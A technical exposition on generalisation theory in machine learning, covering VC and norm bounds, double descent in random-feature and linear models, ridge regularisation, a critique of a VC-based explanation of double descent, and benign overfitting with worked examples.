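A loose bound can still be useful if it ranks models correctly, as the VC bound did when Burges used it to choose a kernel setting. But the VC bound often ranks networks of different widths in the wrong order.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, trained networks with one hidden layer, without regularisation, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images reduced to 100 pixels. On MNIST, 32 hidden units, or about 3,500 weights, were enough for zero training error. The test error kept falling as more units were added, and it did not rise even when there were more weights than training examples. VC theory would lead us to expect a larger gap between training and test error, because the extra units added capacity but could not improve the fit.

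Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro tested whether wider networks do better because they can represent the true pattern more accurately. They trained a network with only four hidden units on MNIST, then replaced every label with that network's output, so that four units were enough to represent the labels perfectly. They did the same for CIFAR-10 with 16 units. Wider networks still had lower test errors, even after the researchers randomly changed 5% of the labels.

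*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) reports bounds on the VC dimension of larger networks, trained on 55,000 images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. For a network with one hidden layer of 600 units, the best known upper bound was 26 million and the test error was 1.8%. With two hidden layers of 1,200 units, the bound was 187 million and the test error was 1.5%.

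Norm bounds can fail in the same way. Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, found that several of them increased with network width on CIFAR-10 while the test error fell. One reason was that the weights start at random values, and their total initial norm grows as units are added. They also found that training moved the first-layer weights a shorter distance from their starting point in wider networks. They used this distance to derive a new bound for networks with one hidden layer, which fell with width in their experiments.

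### How much did these results end?

People still disagree about how much of learning theory these experiments discredited. A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, calls the random-label paper a "bombshell" for attempts to explain neural networks with generalisation bounds. But it acknowledges that bounds based on the trained network's weights or margin were still possible. Researchers pursued these for several years, until a 2019 paper by Nagarajan and Kolter raised a deeper objection to uniform convergence. One commenter on the essay recommended Andrew Gordon Wilson's paper *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, which they found very convincing.

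*Quick Paper Review*, by the essay's author, discusses a proposed "learning mechanics", which would predict the average behaviour of training instead of giving worst-case guarantees. The author doubted the proposal's stronger claims, but a few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, reported finding parts of the work on infinitely wide or deep networks much more interesting than expected.

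The random-label experiment ruled out explanations based on the hypothesis class alone. It did not rule out structural risk minimisation or margin bounds, which already assigned different penalties to different rules in the same class. The evidence against existing norm and margin bounds comes from kernel methods trained on noisy data and from wider networks, and it leaves room for better measures. Sterkenburg and colleagues also think that anyone who wants a guarantee for every distribution should still follow the classical advice to use a simple class or accept a worse fit in exchange for simplicity. In their view, the theory no longer explains why these models generalise, because the models do neither.

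## Why can test error fall again as more features are added?

When a model has just enough features to fit its training data exactly, only one exact fit exists, and it often has very large weights and predicts badly. With more features than training examples, the model can fit the data exactly in many ways, and common training methods choose the fit with the smallest weights. As the model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold (the size at which an exact fit first becomes possible), and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) called this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

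### Random Fourier features on handwritten digits

The main example in that paper used random Fourier features. To make one feature, we draw a vector v of random numbers, one for each coordinate of the input x, and compute the wave e^(iv·x), whose real and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine of v·x. The vector v sets the wave's direction and frequency and stays fixed, while training adjusts only the weight on each wave. If the numbers in v come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/σ, the average inner product of two inputs' features is the Gaussian kernel of width σ. A model with N waves therefore approximates a Gaussian kernel machine, more closely as N grows.

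Belkin and colleagues trained such models on 10,000 MNIST digits, with N ranging from far below 10,000 to well above it. They fitted the weights by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when N was larger than 10,000. For small N, the test error followed the textbook U shape. At N = 10,000, the model fitted the training data exactly but could not classify new digits. As N increased further, the test error fell below the lowest value it had reached before the peak. The Gaussian kernel, which corresponds to infinitely many waves, did better than any finite number of them. The norm of the weights was highest at N = 10,000 and then fell along with the test error.

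The threshold is at N = n because least squares has to match a number for every example. By Cover's count, matching only the signs takes about half as many features when the labels are random.

Belkin and colleagues found similar curves for photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup posts, though each curve came from a single run. They also trained neural networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits. Test error peaked near 40,000 weights (about 50 hidden units), or one weight for each combination of example and class. By the same count, ImageNet would require about a billion weights, and Belkin and colleagues suggested that many ImageNet networks are below that threshold. But Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with far fewer weights, and it fit 95% of ImageNet's labels after they were randomized, so the count is a poor guide to when a classifier can fit its labels.

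### Sightings since 1989

Belkin and colleagues thought that researchers might have overlooked the second fall because classical statistics mostly used small, fixed sets of features, or regularised larger ones. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, replied that others had seen it long before. In 1989, Vallet and colleagues found the peak in test error in experiments with minimum-norm regression on artificial data. Opper and colleagues gave the first theoretical account in 1990. Skurichina and Duin showed in 1998 that adding pure-noise features can improve a model at this peak, and in 2000 Duin published curves for real data that closely resemble the later ones. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) uses an older name for the phenomenon, "peaking". Loog and colleagues acknowledged that Belkin and colleagues' paper went significantly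 further, because it also covered neural networks and random forests.

The 1989 experiments varied the number of examples, n, instead of the number of features, N. Test error depends on the ratio of the two, so more data can make a model with a fixed N worse if it brings n closer to N.

### Three fits to two papayas

A small example shows why the error peaks and then falls. Suppose the newcomer now gives each papaya a sweetness score, and the true score is half the sum of the first two features. The first papaya has features (1, 1, 0), and the newcomer correctly records a score of 1. The second has features (1, 1.01, 1) and a true score of 1.005, but the newcomer records 1.1. We fit these two scores by least squares using one, two or three features, then predict the score of a new papaya with features (1, 2, 0), whose true score is 1.5.

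| Features used | Fitted weights | Sum of squared weights | Predicted score (true score 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| First two | −9, 10 | 181 | 11 |
| All three | 0.50, 0.50, 0.095 | 0.51 | 1.50 |

With one feature, the model can't distinguish the two papayas, so it predicts the average of their scores for both. With two features, exactly one set of weights fits both scores. The papayas differ by only 0.01 in the second feature but by 0.1 in their scores, so the weight on that feature must be 10. The new papaya differs from the first by 1 in that feature, so its predicted score is far too high.

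The third feature has nothing to do with sweetness, but it differs between the two papayas. The model can now fit the recording error with a weight of 0.095 on the third feature, and under the minimum-norm rule, it does so instead of putting a large weight on the second. A new papaya whose third feature is 1 would still get a score that is too high by about 0.095, but this is much less harmful than an error of 9.5.

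*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) shows that gradient descent on the squared error finds the minimum-norm solution, even when we don't ask for it explicitly, if the weights start at zero and the steps are small enough. Every step adds a combination of the training examples' feature vectors to the weights, so the weights never acquire a component at right angles to all of those vectors. Such a component would increase the norm without changing the fit to the training data.

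### Dividing by small singular values

The same thing happens in larger problems. We can use the same rotated features as for ridge regression, where sⱼ² is the jth feature's sum of squares over the training set. The singular value sⱼ is small if the training examples hardly differ in that direction. Least squares divides by sⱼ to find the corresponding weight, so if the labels contain noise of variance σ², the noise in that weight has variance σ²/sⱼ².

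Suppose there are 1,000 examples and the features are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. With 500 features, the smallest sⱼ² is about 86, and with 900 it is about 2.6. With 1,000 it is usually below 0.001, which multiplies the noise variance in that direction by more than 1,000. New examples vary as much in that direction as in any other, so the error in the weight fully affects the predictions for them. With 2,000 features, the smallest nonzero sⱼ² rises to about 172, because 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions are very unlikely to be nearly redundant.

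The test error of random-feature models can have two peaks. *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting* (2020) attributes one peak to small eigenvalues (the squares of singular values), which gradually disappear as the feature map becomes more nonlinear.

### A formula for both sides of the peak

Hastie and colleagues calculated the error exactly in the limit of large n and N. In the simplest case, the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and each label is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance σ². Let r² be the sum of the squared true weights and let q = N/n. The excess error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free label:

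excess error = σ²q/(1 − q) for q < 1,

excess error = r²(1 − 1/q) + σ²/(q − 1) for q > 1.

Below the threshold, the only source of error is amplified noise. For normally distributed features, the sum of σ²/sⱼ² over all N directions averages σ²N/(n − N − 1), which tends to σ²q/(1 − q). Above the threshold, there are only n nonzero singular values, so n and N swap places and the average becomes σ²n/(N − n − 1), which tends to σ²/(q − 1).

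The term r²(1 − 1/q) is the part of the signal that the minimum-norm solution misses. The feature vectors of the n examples span only n of the N dimensions, and the solution has no component outside that span. On average, a fraction n/N of the true weight vector's squared length lies within the span, and the solution misses the rest.

With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the formula gives:

| q = N/n | Lost signal | Amplified noise | Excess error | Squared norm of fitted weights |
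|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |

A model that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 5, and the fits near the threshold have about twice that error. The second fall stops at about 3.5, near q = 1.8, and the error then rises towards 5 because the model loses signal faster than it reduces noise. The norm keeps falling throughout, so a smaller norm does not always mean a smaller error.

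In this case, any model with q below about 0.77 has a lower error than the best model above the threshold, where the second fall occurs. But the formula assumes that the N features contain the whole signal, however small N is, so adding features can only make the true weights harder to estimate.

### When new features carry missing signal

In practice, people add features because the existing ones can't represent the pattern. Hastie and colleagues also analysed this case. Suppose the features in the model carry a share κ of the signal, and the missing features are independent of them. The missing signal, r²(1 − κ), adds directly to the excess error because the model can't predict it. It also makes the training labels vary in a way the model can't distinguish from noise, so we replace σ² in the formula with σ² + r²(1 − κ). We also replace r² with r²κ, since the model's features carry only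 that part of the signal.

More features can now reduce both the missing signal and the amplified noise. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1 as before, suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + q)². The lowest excess error is 4.6 below the threshold, near q = 0.2, and 4.1 above it, near q = 2.8, so the larger model is better. If the first few features capture the signal much faster, so that the missing share is 1/(1 + q)⁵, the lowest excess error is 2.2 below the threshold and 3.5 above it, so the smaller model is better.

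Missing signal may also explain why the MNIST peak was so high, even though few of the digits are mislabeled. A limited set of random waves can't represent the true pattern exactly, and the part they miss acts as noise. *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression* likewise attributes the peak in random-feature models to the random choice of features. The kernel model it studies has no such randomness, and there only noisy labels produce the corresponding peak.

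The advantage of large models is clearer when many features measure the same few things. Hastie and colleagues considered features that are noisy measurements of a small number of hidden variables, like readings from hundreds of unreliable instruments for measuring ripeness. Each new instrument helps to average out the errors of the others. For natural choices of the settings, test error falls steadily as features are added above the threshold, and it is lowest with the largest number of features. Whether an exact fit to noisy labels is harmless depends on how the features' variance is spread across directions.

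Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, derived exact limits for a one-dimensional relative of random Fourier features. A signal consists of D waves with equal average strength, and its total strength is 1. We observe it at a random share a of D points and fit it with a random share b of the waves, so q = b/a. If σ² is the total strength of the noise, the error tends to

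1 − 2b + (1 + σ²)b(1 − b)/(a − b) for b < a,

1 − 2a + (1 + σ²)a(1 − a)/(b − a) for b > a,

and it is infinite at b = a. Earlier work had covered only noiseless signals with b of at least a.

If we observe 80% of the points without noise, the best model below the threshold uses 40% of the waves and has an error of 0.8. A model that uses all the waves has an error of 0.2. If we observe half the points or fewer, the error starts at 1 with no waves, rises to the peak without falling first, and then falls.

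Xu and colleagues conclude that small models may be preferable when noise is high, but their formulas imply that it is then best to use no waves and predict zero if the noise is stronger than the signal. If the noise is weaker (σ² below 1), using every wave beats every model below the threshold. This assumes the waves are chosen at random. Someone who knew which waves were strongest could include them first, and a small model would then do better.

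### Ridge regularisation can remove the peak

The peak comes from dividing by small singular values, so a ridge penalty should reduce it. With a penalty of λ‖w‖², the noise in direction j has variance σ²sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)² instead of σ²/sⱼ². This is never more than σ²/(4λ), however small sⱼ is. The penalty also shrinks the true signal, so λ should not be too large.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, found the best value for independent, normally distributed features. It is λ = Nσ²/r², whatever the number of examples, and the average excess error is then the average of

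Σⱼ σ²/(sⱼ² + λ),

where the sum covers all N directions, including those with sⱼ = 0. Adding an example can increase the ordered singular values but never reduce them. Each term can therefore only stay the same or fall, so more data never hurts on average. Each term is also at most σ²/λ = r²/N, so the total is at most r², the error from always predicting zero.

For the five values of q in the earlier table, the limiting excess errors with the best penalty are 0.7, 1.6, 2.0, 3.1 and 4.2. The penalty removes the peak, but the error still rises with q because the total signal stays the same while the number of features grows. Nakkiran and colleagues also studied a fixed problem in which each model is trained on a random projection of the inputs onto N dimensions. With the best penalty, a larger model was never worse on average.

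A ridge penalty can also change the best number of features. In the example where the missing share is 1/(1 + q)², ridge with the best penalty has its lowest error, about 3.2, close to q = 1, where the unpenalised fit has its highest error. The minimum-norm fit's lowest error, with any number of features, is 4.1. We can't calculate the best penalty without knowing r² and σ², but Hastie and colleagues proved that, for independent features, choosing it by cross-validation (testing on examples left out of training) works equally well in the limit.

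These guarantees don't extend to all data. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed data with unusual features and uneven noise for which more examples increase the error even with the best penalty. For correlated normal features, they only conjectured that this can't happen. In their experiments with random features and convolutional networks, though, the penalty reduced or removed the peak. Loog and colleagues note that in Duin's experiments, linear support vector machines, which also favour small weights, had no peak.

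In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) found the same behaviour in a practical problem. They reconstructed maps of sea surface temperature, with 44,219 locations each, from the readings of up to 200 sensors. The model described each map as a combination of 100 patterns, so the sensors corresponded to examples and the patterns to features. Without regularisation, sensor noise or temperature variation outside the 100 patterns could make the error spike, usually near 100 sensors. When they added regularisation, the error did not spike in any setting they tried. Engineers commonly use as many sensors as patterns, but Klishin and colleagues identify this as the worst choice for an unregularised reconstruction, where using fewer sensors can reduce the error.

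### What belongs on the horizontal axis?

Everyone in this debate accepts that test error can rise and then fall again as N increases, but they disagree about whether a model with more features is always more complex. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that the published curves for linear regression, decision trees and boosting plot two kinds of complexity one after the other on the same axis, and that neither kind produces double descent on its own.

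Decision trees are the clearest case. Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging over more trees. Test error followed a U or L shape as the single tree grew, and only fell as the number of trees increased. The peak appeared where they switched from adding leaves to adding trees. Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

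For random Fourier features, Curth and colleagues proved that the minimum-norm solution is the same as a two-step procedure. The first step finds the n directions in feature space in which the n training examples vary, without using the labels. The second fits n weights by ordinary least squares. Once the number of features exceeds n, extra features improve the directions, but the second step still fits only n weights. When they varied the number of directions and the number of extra features separately, test error was U-shaped in the number of directions but only fell as features were added. By alternating between adding directions and adding features, they produced several peaks in test error, including in models that never fitted the training data exactly.

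This is compatible with the explanation based on singular values. Keeping fewer directions discards those in which the examples vary least, which have the smallest singular values. This is another form of regularisation, so it should move or remove the peak. If we keep every direction, as the minimum-norm solution does, the peak is still at N = n.

Curth and colleagues also proposed a measure to replace the number of parameters. All the methods they studied predict a weighted sum of the training labels, s₁(x)y₁ + … + sₙ(x)yₙ. The measure, called the effective number of parameters, is n times the average of s₁(x)² + … + sₙ(x)² over test inputs. For a rule that averages the k nearest neighbours, it equals n/k. For the minimum-norm solution, it falls as N grows past n. When they plotted test error against this measure, the second descent folded back toward smaller values, and each part of the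 curve had a classical shape.

In the isotropic model, the effective number of parameters equals n/σ² times the amplified noise. With 1,000 examples, the five rows of the earlier table have 1,000, 9,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 250 effective parameters. The models at q = 0.5 and q = 2 both have 1,000, but their excess errors are 1.0 and 3.5, because the larger model also loses signal. The effective number of parameters alone therefore does not determine the error, and the folded plot has two branches.

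Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that such a measure rules out double descent by construction, because it is implicitly based on the test error. They also distinguish the complexity of a model from that of the function it learns, since a complex model can learn a simple function. Their own measure depends only on the features. It is one minus the squared cosine of the angle between two inputs' feature vectors, averaged over pairs of inputs, so it is 0 if all the vectors are parallel and close to 1 if most are nearly at right angles.

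By this measure, double descent persists for random Fourier features and random forests. It disappears for neural networks and gradient boosting, whose features change during training, because their measured complexity eventually falls as the models get larger. In the original MNIST experiment, the second fall in the neural networks' test error began exactly where Belkin and colleagues changed how they initialised the weights, so Allerbo and Schön suspect the change caused it. On CIFAR-10, Allerbo and Schön initialised every network the same way and still saw double descent when they plotted error against the number of hidden units, but not when they plotted it against their measure.

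The result for random Fourier features is expected, because any measure that always increases with N keeps the models in the same order. Plotting test error against such a measure can stretch or compress the curve but cannot remove a peak. For the complex waves described earlier, Allerbo and Schön's measure is on average (1 − 1/N) times its value for the Gaussian kernel. It rises by less than 0.02% between N = 5,000 and N = 50,000, while the MNIST test error climbed to its peak and fell again over the same range. The measure is therefore consistent with double descent but does little to explain it. The VC dimension also grows as we add random waves, so plotting test error against it would not remove the peak either.

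## Can VC theory explain the second fall in test error?

A VC bound based on the number of features keeps rising past the interpolation threshold, while the test error falls. Lee and Cherkassky (2022), in *VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent*, blame this mismatch on misuse of the theory and argue that classical VC bounds can "fully explain" double descent. This claim is bolder than the usual one. The review *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning*, for example, says that the bounds and double descent are compatible because the bounds describe only the worst case.

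### Small weights and a faster rate

Lee and Cherkassky say that critics of VC theory make two mistakes. The critics equate the VC dimension with the number of parameters, although it can be larger or smaller. They also use bounds whose penalty is of order √(d/n), although VC theory gives a faster rate for rules that make few training errors.

The bound that Lee and Cherkassky prefer limits the gap relative to the size of the error. Let T be the training error. With probability at least 1 − η, every rule in the class satisfies

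test error − T ≤ √(ε × test error),

where ε grows with d and shrinks with n. Solving for the test error gives

test error ≤ T + (ε/2)(1 + √(1 + 4T/ε)),

ε = (a₁/n)[d(ln(a₂n/d) + 1) − ln(η/4)].

If T is zero, the bound is ε, which shrinks at the faster rate. Lee and Cherkassky set η to 4/√n, or 0.14 for 800 examples, so even a valid bound could fail for one sample in seven.

For d they use the estimate

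d ≤ min(‖w‖², N) + 1,

which requires all the training examples' feature vectors to lie in a ball of radius 1. This is the earlier limit on shattering with a margin, R²/γ², with R = 1 and γ = 1/‖w‖.

Together, the two formulas can produce a double descent. With few features, d is about N + 1, so adding features lowers T but raises the penalty, and the bound is U-shaped. Past the threshold, T is zero and the bound changes only with d. Adding features then reduces ‖w‖² for the minimum-norm solution, which lowers d and therefore the bound.

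### Following the curve on handwritten digits

Lee and Cherkassky tested this on MNIST images of the digits 5 and 8, with 800 for training and 2,000 for testing. They computed N random features of each image, either Fourier waves or ReLU units with random weights, and trained a linear classifier on them using either least squares or a support vector machine. For each N, they put the training error and the squared norm of the weights into the formulas and compared the result with the measured test error.

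With least squares, the training error reached zero at about 800 features, one per training image. Beyond that point, the test error and the squared norm had similar shapes, and the computed curve fell with the measured test error. Below about 800 features, the computed curve had its minimum close to that of the test error. This match was less clear for the support vector machine, which reached zero training error at about 100 features because it only has to get the signs right.

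The formula also reproduced the finding that extra training data can increase test error. Lee and Cherkassky fixed the number of features at 500 or 1,500 and varied the number of training images. Near the threshold, a smaller training set can give a smaller norm, so the formula predicts a lower test error.

They also trained networks whose hidden layer learned its features, using 200 images and 6,000 passes over the data. No formula gives the VC dimension of such a network from its weight norm, so they used the squared norm of the output weights as a stand-in. The computed curve was close to the test error wherever the training error was below 1%. They later reported similar results for networks with two hidden layers and for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. But the output weights describe only a linear classifier over the learned features, so the stand-in does not measure how much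 learning those features enlarges the hypothesis class.

### Constants that set the height

The constants a₁ and a₂ strongly affect the result. VC theory gives a₁ = 4 and a₂ = 2 for the worst case. Lee and Cherkassky consider these values too pessimistic for real data and choose smaller ones. They recommend a₁ = a₂ = 1 in the first version of their paper and use a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1 in a later version.

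The table shows the bound for zero training error, without the small confidence term −ln(η/4). The last column is for a model with 2,000 features. Lee and Cherkassky report a squared norm of 3.3 and a test error of 3.7% for this model.

| Constants | Bound when d/n = 0.1 | Bound when d = 4.3 and n = 800 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 1, a₂ = 1 | 0.33 | 3.3% |
| a₁ = 3, a₂ = 1 | 0.99 | 10% |
| a₁ = 4, a₂ = 2 | 1.60 | 15% |

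With the smallest constants, the "bound" for the 2,000-feature model is slightly below the measured error. Adding the confidence term raises it to 3.8%, just above the measured error. This close agreement depends on constants that don't come from any theorem.

When Lee and Cherkassky corrupted 5% of the labels, the curve with a₁ = a₂ = 1 was below the measured test error, especially past the threshold. A guaranteed bound may fail on an occasional unlucky sample, but it should not be below the measured errors along much of a curve. Lee and Cherkassky responded by raising a₁ to 3, and they found a good match for several levels of label noise, for images with added pixel noise, and for CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and cars.

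A formula adjusted in this way is a calibrated curve that may predict well on data like those used to choose the constants, but it gives no guarantee for other data. One value of a₁ worked for several datasets, which is some evidence that the calibration carries over. But all these datasets were small two-class image problems, and the new constants overestimate the error of the clean 2,000-feature model almost threefold.

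With the worst-case constants, the faster rate also helps less than Lee and Cherkassky's complaint about critics suggests. Lecture slides by Scott (2006) give a square-root version of the VC bound:

test error ≤ T + √([d(ln(2n/d) + 1) + ln(4/δ)]/n).

At d/n = 0.1, with no training errors and without the confidence term, this bound is 0.63, compared with 1.60 for the supposedly better, faster bound. The faster bound is tighter only when d/n is below about 0.01, the point at which both give about 25%. For 800 examples, that means a VC dimension of at most about 8, so the argument depends heavily on the claim that d is tiny.

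### The length of the feature vectors

To satisfy the condition on the estimate of d, Lee and Cherkassky rescale every feature to lie between −1 and 1. But this puts the vectors of N features in a cube whose corners are √N from the centre, so with 2,000 features a vector can have a length of about 45. Each complex Fourier wave has size 1, so a vector of N of them always has length √N.

For a ball of radius R, the estimate should be min(R²‖w‖², N) + 1. If R² is 2,000 and ‖w‖² is 3.3, the product is 6,600. The number of features, N, is smaller, so the estimate is 2,001 instead of 4.3. That is more than twice the number of training images, and the bound is vacuous with any of the constants in the table.

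The ball need not be centred on the origin, and a smaller one can contain the images if their features are similar. But R² would have to be about 24, barely 1% of its possible maximum, to bring the product down to 80. Even then, d/n would be about 0.1, and the bound would be 33% with the smallest constants. For random features of a fixed size, R² also grows in proportion to N, wherever we centre the ball.

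Part of the second fall is an artefact of leaving out R. Suppose we record every feature twice. The minimum-norm solution splits each weight equally between the two copies, so the predictions stay the same. But the squares of the two half-weights add up to half the square of the original weight, so ‖w‖² halves and the computed test error falls. The correct product, R²‖w‖², does not change, because R² doubles.

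The formula can predict a low test error even when the labels are random. Suppose a newcomer labels 800 papayas by tossing coins, then gives each papaya 80,000 features, each set to +1 or −1 by a coin toss. The feature vectors have a squared length of 80,000 and are almost at right angles to one another, so the weights of the minimum-norm fit have a squared norm of about 800/80,000, or 0.01. The training error is zero and the estimate of d is 1.01. The true test error is 50%, but the formula predicts about 1.4% with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and only 6% with the worst-case constants.

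If we include R², the estimate of d rises to about 800, the number of training examples, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

### Which class has this VC dimension?

Correcting the length doesn't settle which hypothesis class the estimate describes. It can't be the class of all linear classifiers with small weights, because limiting the weights leaves the VC dimension unchanged at N + 1.

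Lee and Cherkassky say that the VC dimension depends on the training algorithm, so we could measure it for the class of rules that the algorithm can produce. But with at least 800 linearly independent features, least squares can fit every possible labelling of the 800 training images. This class therefore shatters those images and has a VC dimension of at least 800. A value of 4.3 describes only the rule that training found for the true labels.

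The estimate comes from a theorem about separating boundaries with a margin. *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1999) states the theorem in a form that leaves the labels of points inside the margin undefined, the difficulty Burges raised. Mount (2015), in *How sure are you that large margin implies low VC dimension?*, traced the proof in Vapnik's 1998 textbook and found that it uses the margin over the training and future points together, so the margin on the training points alone can be too wide. A later theorem in the book drops this condition, but Mount found no proof that this is allowed.

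The data-dependent margin bounds described earlier repair this, and they are the best theoretical support for Lee and Cherkassky's formula. An exact least-squares fit to labels of +1 and −1 puts every training output at exactly +1 or −1, so its margin is 1/‖w‖. If we substitute R²‖w‖² for d in their zero-error formula, with a₁ = a₂ = 1, the result is

(R²‖w‖²/n)(ln(n/(R²‖w‖²)) + 1),

which is the main term of the bound that Larsen and Schalburg proved in 2025 for classifiers through the origin. The theorem multiplies this term by an unspecified constant, and it includes R. It therefore supports the way the formula depends on the norm, but not the low numbers that Lee and Cherkassky calculate.

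### Choosing a model from the curve

A formula can be useful without being a guarantee. Burges, for example, used a very loose VC estimate to choose a kernel setting. Lee and Cherkassky can defend their curve in a similar way, because they compute it from the training data alone and, in their least-squares experiments, it rises and falls at about the right numbers of features. Past the threshold, changing a₁ only stretches the curve vertically, so no choice of a₁ could have created the fall.

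The norm does track test error in some models where the feature vectors have a fixed length. In *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed regression on random features, dividing each feature by √N so that adding features does not lengthen the vectors. When they plotted test error against the norm of the weights, the double descent disappeared. Past the threshold, test error rose with the norm, almost linearly if regularisation was weak.

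But a model below the threshold and one above it can have the same norm, and Wang and colleagues found that the one above consistently had the lower test error, so the norm alone does not determine test error. Lee and Cherkassky's formula can in principle give different results for such models, because it also uses the training error.

Past the threshold the training error is always zero, so the formula can rank models only by the norm, which can fall while the test error rises, as it did in the earlier regression example with independent features. Multiplying the squared norm by N to allow for the longer feature vectors does not fix this. As the number of features grows from two to five times the number of examples, the product still falls by about a tenth while the test error rises. Anyone choosing the number of features by the norm would pick the worse model, while a test on held-out data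 would usually reveal the mistake.

Researchers also risk choosing a measure of capacity because it gives the desired plot. Liu (2025), one of Wang's co-authors, quotes Ben Recht's remark that by defining capacity at random, "I can [...] see whatever curve I want to see." The norm is less arbitrary, since Vapnik and Bartlett used it to control capacity in the 1990s, long before Belkin and colleagues named double descent. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) makes the same point as Lee and Cherkassky, that the number of parameters may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models.

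The rise and fall of the norm explains much of the curve's shape in these experiments, including the peak, where small singular values increase both the weights and the test error. The close numerical agreement comes from adjustable constants and from leaving out the length of the feature vectors. With the proven constants and the correct length, the bound for the 2,000-feature model would be vacuous unless the feature vectors lie in a much smaller ball than rescaling guarantees.

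## When does fitting noise in many dimensions harm prediction?

A model with far more features than training examples can still overfit. Whether fitting noisy labels exactly harms its predictions depends on how much the features vary in each direction and which directions carry the signal.

Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) showed in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* that fitting noisy labels harms the predictions of large neural networks. They flipped some of the labels on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, trained a large network until it fitted every label, and tested it on correctly labelled photographs. Flipping more labels raised the test error, and adding training images did not eliminate the extra error. In their classification experiments with exact fits, the test error settled at roughly the share of flipped labels. Networks that fitted every label on photographs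 of the house numbers 0 and 1 behaved the same way, but stopping training early brought the test error close to zero.

In other problems, an exact fit to noise costs almost nothing. The theory is most complete for linear regression.

### Two effective ranks

In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when the minimum-norm solution predicts almost as well as the best linear rule despite fitting noisy labels exactly. They called this benign overfitting.

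We first rotate the features so that they are uncorrelated in the population, and list their variances from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The tail is what remains after we remove the first k directions. Bartlett and colleagues measure its size by two effective ranks:

r_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)/λₖ₊₁,

R_k = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)²/(λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

If all the variances are equal, both ranks equal the number of directions in the tail. If a few directions dominate, both are smaller. For example, a tail with variances 1, ½ and ½ has an r of 2 and an R of about 2.7.

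The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which r_k is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. The first k* directions are the strong ones, and the tail after them has an effective rank larger than the sample size. If the labels contain noise of variance σ², fitting that noise adds an excess error of order

σ²(k*/n + n/R),

where R is the effective rank R_k of the tail after the cut-off. Bartlett and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds of this form that differ only by constant factors. If k* is itself at least some fixed fraction of n, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of σ², and the overfitting is not benign.

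Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, 10 strong directions and a tail of 100,000 directions with equal variance. Fitting the noise then adds about (10/1,000 + 1,000/100,000)σ², or 0.02σ², to the prediction error. With a tail of only 2,000 directions, it adds about (10/1,000 + 1,000/2,000)σ², or 0.51σ².

These figures ignore the theorem's constants, and the second also assumes that b is at most 2. For features of equal variance, the exact formula given earlier is σ²/(q − 1), where q is the ratio of features to examples. It gives 0.01σ² for the long tail and 1.0σ² for the short one, so the first estimate is accurate and the second is half the true value.

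### Where the noise goes

A long tail helps because it in effect gives each training papaya a private feature, much like the ones that Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini found hidden in support vector machines. Suppose each strong direction has variance 1 and each of the 100,000 tail directions has variance 0.0001. The tail part of a papaya's feature vector then has a squared length of about 10. The tail parts of two different papayas typically have an inner product of 0.03, so they are almost at right angles.

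Suppose the newcomer records one papaya's sweetness with an error of ε. To fit this error, the minimum-norm solution adds roughly ε/10 times that papaya's tail vector to the weights. This changes the prediction for that papaya by ε, but for a new papaya by only about 0.003ε. The changes from 1,000 such errors partly cancel and add a variance of about 0.01σ² to each new prediction, which is the n/R term. The other term, k*/n, is the usual variance from estimating 10 weights from 1,000 noisy labels.

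If the tail has the same total variance but only 2,000 directions, the tail vectors overlap more. Each error then changes a new prediction by about 0.022ε, seven times as much as before, and the added variance is about 0.5σ².

### Why the signal must be in the strong directions

The minimum-norm solution fits any signal in the tail as it fits noise, through features that are nearly private to each training papaya. The fitted signal therefore has almost no effect on predictions for new papayas.

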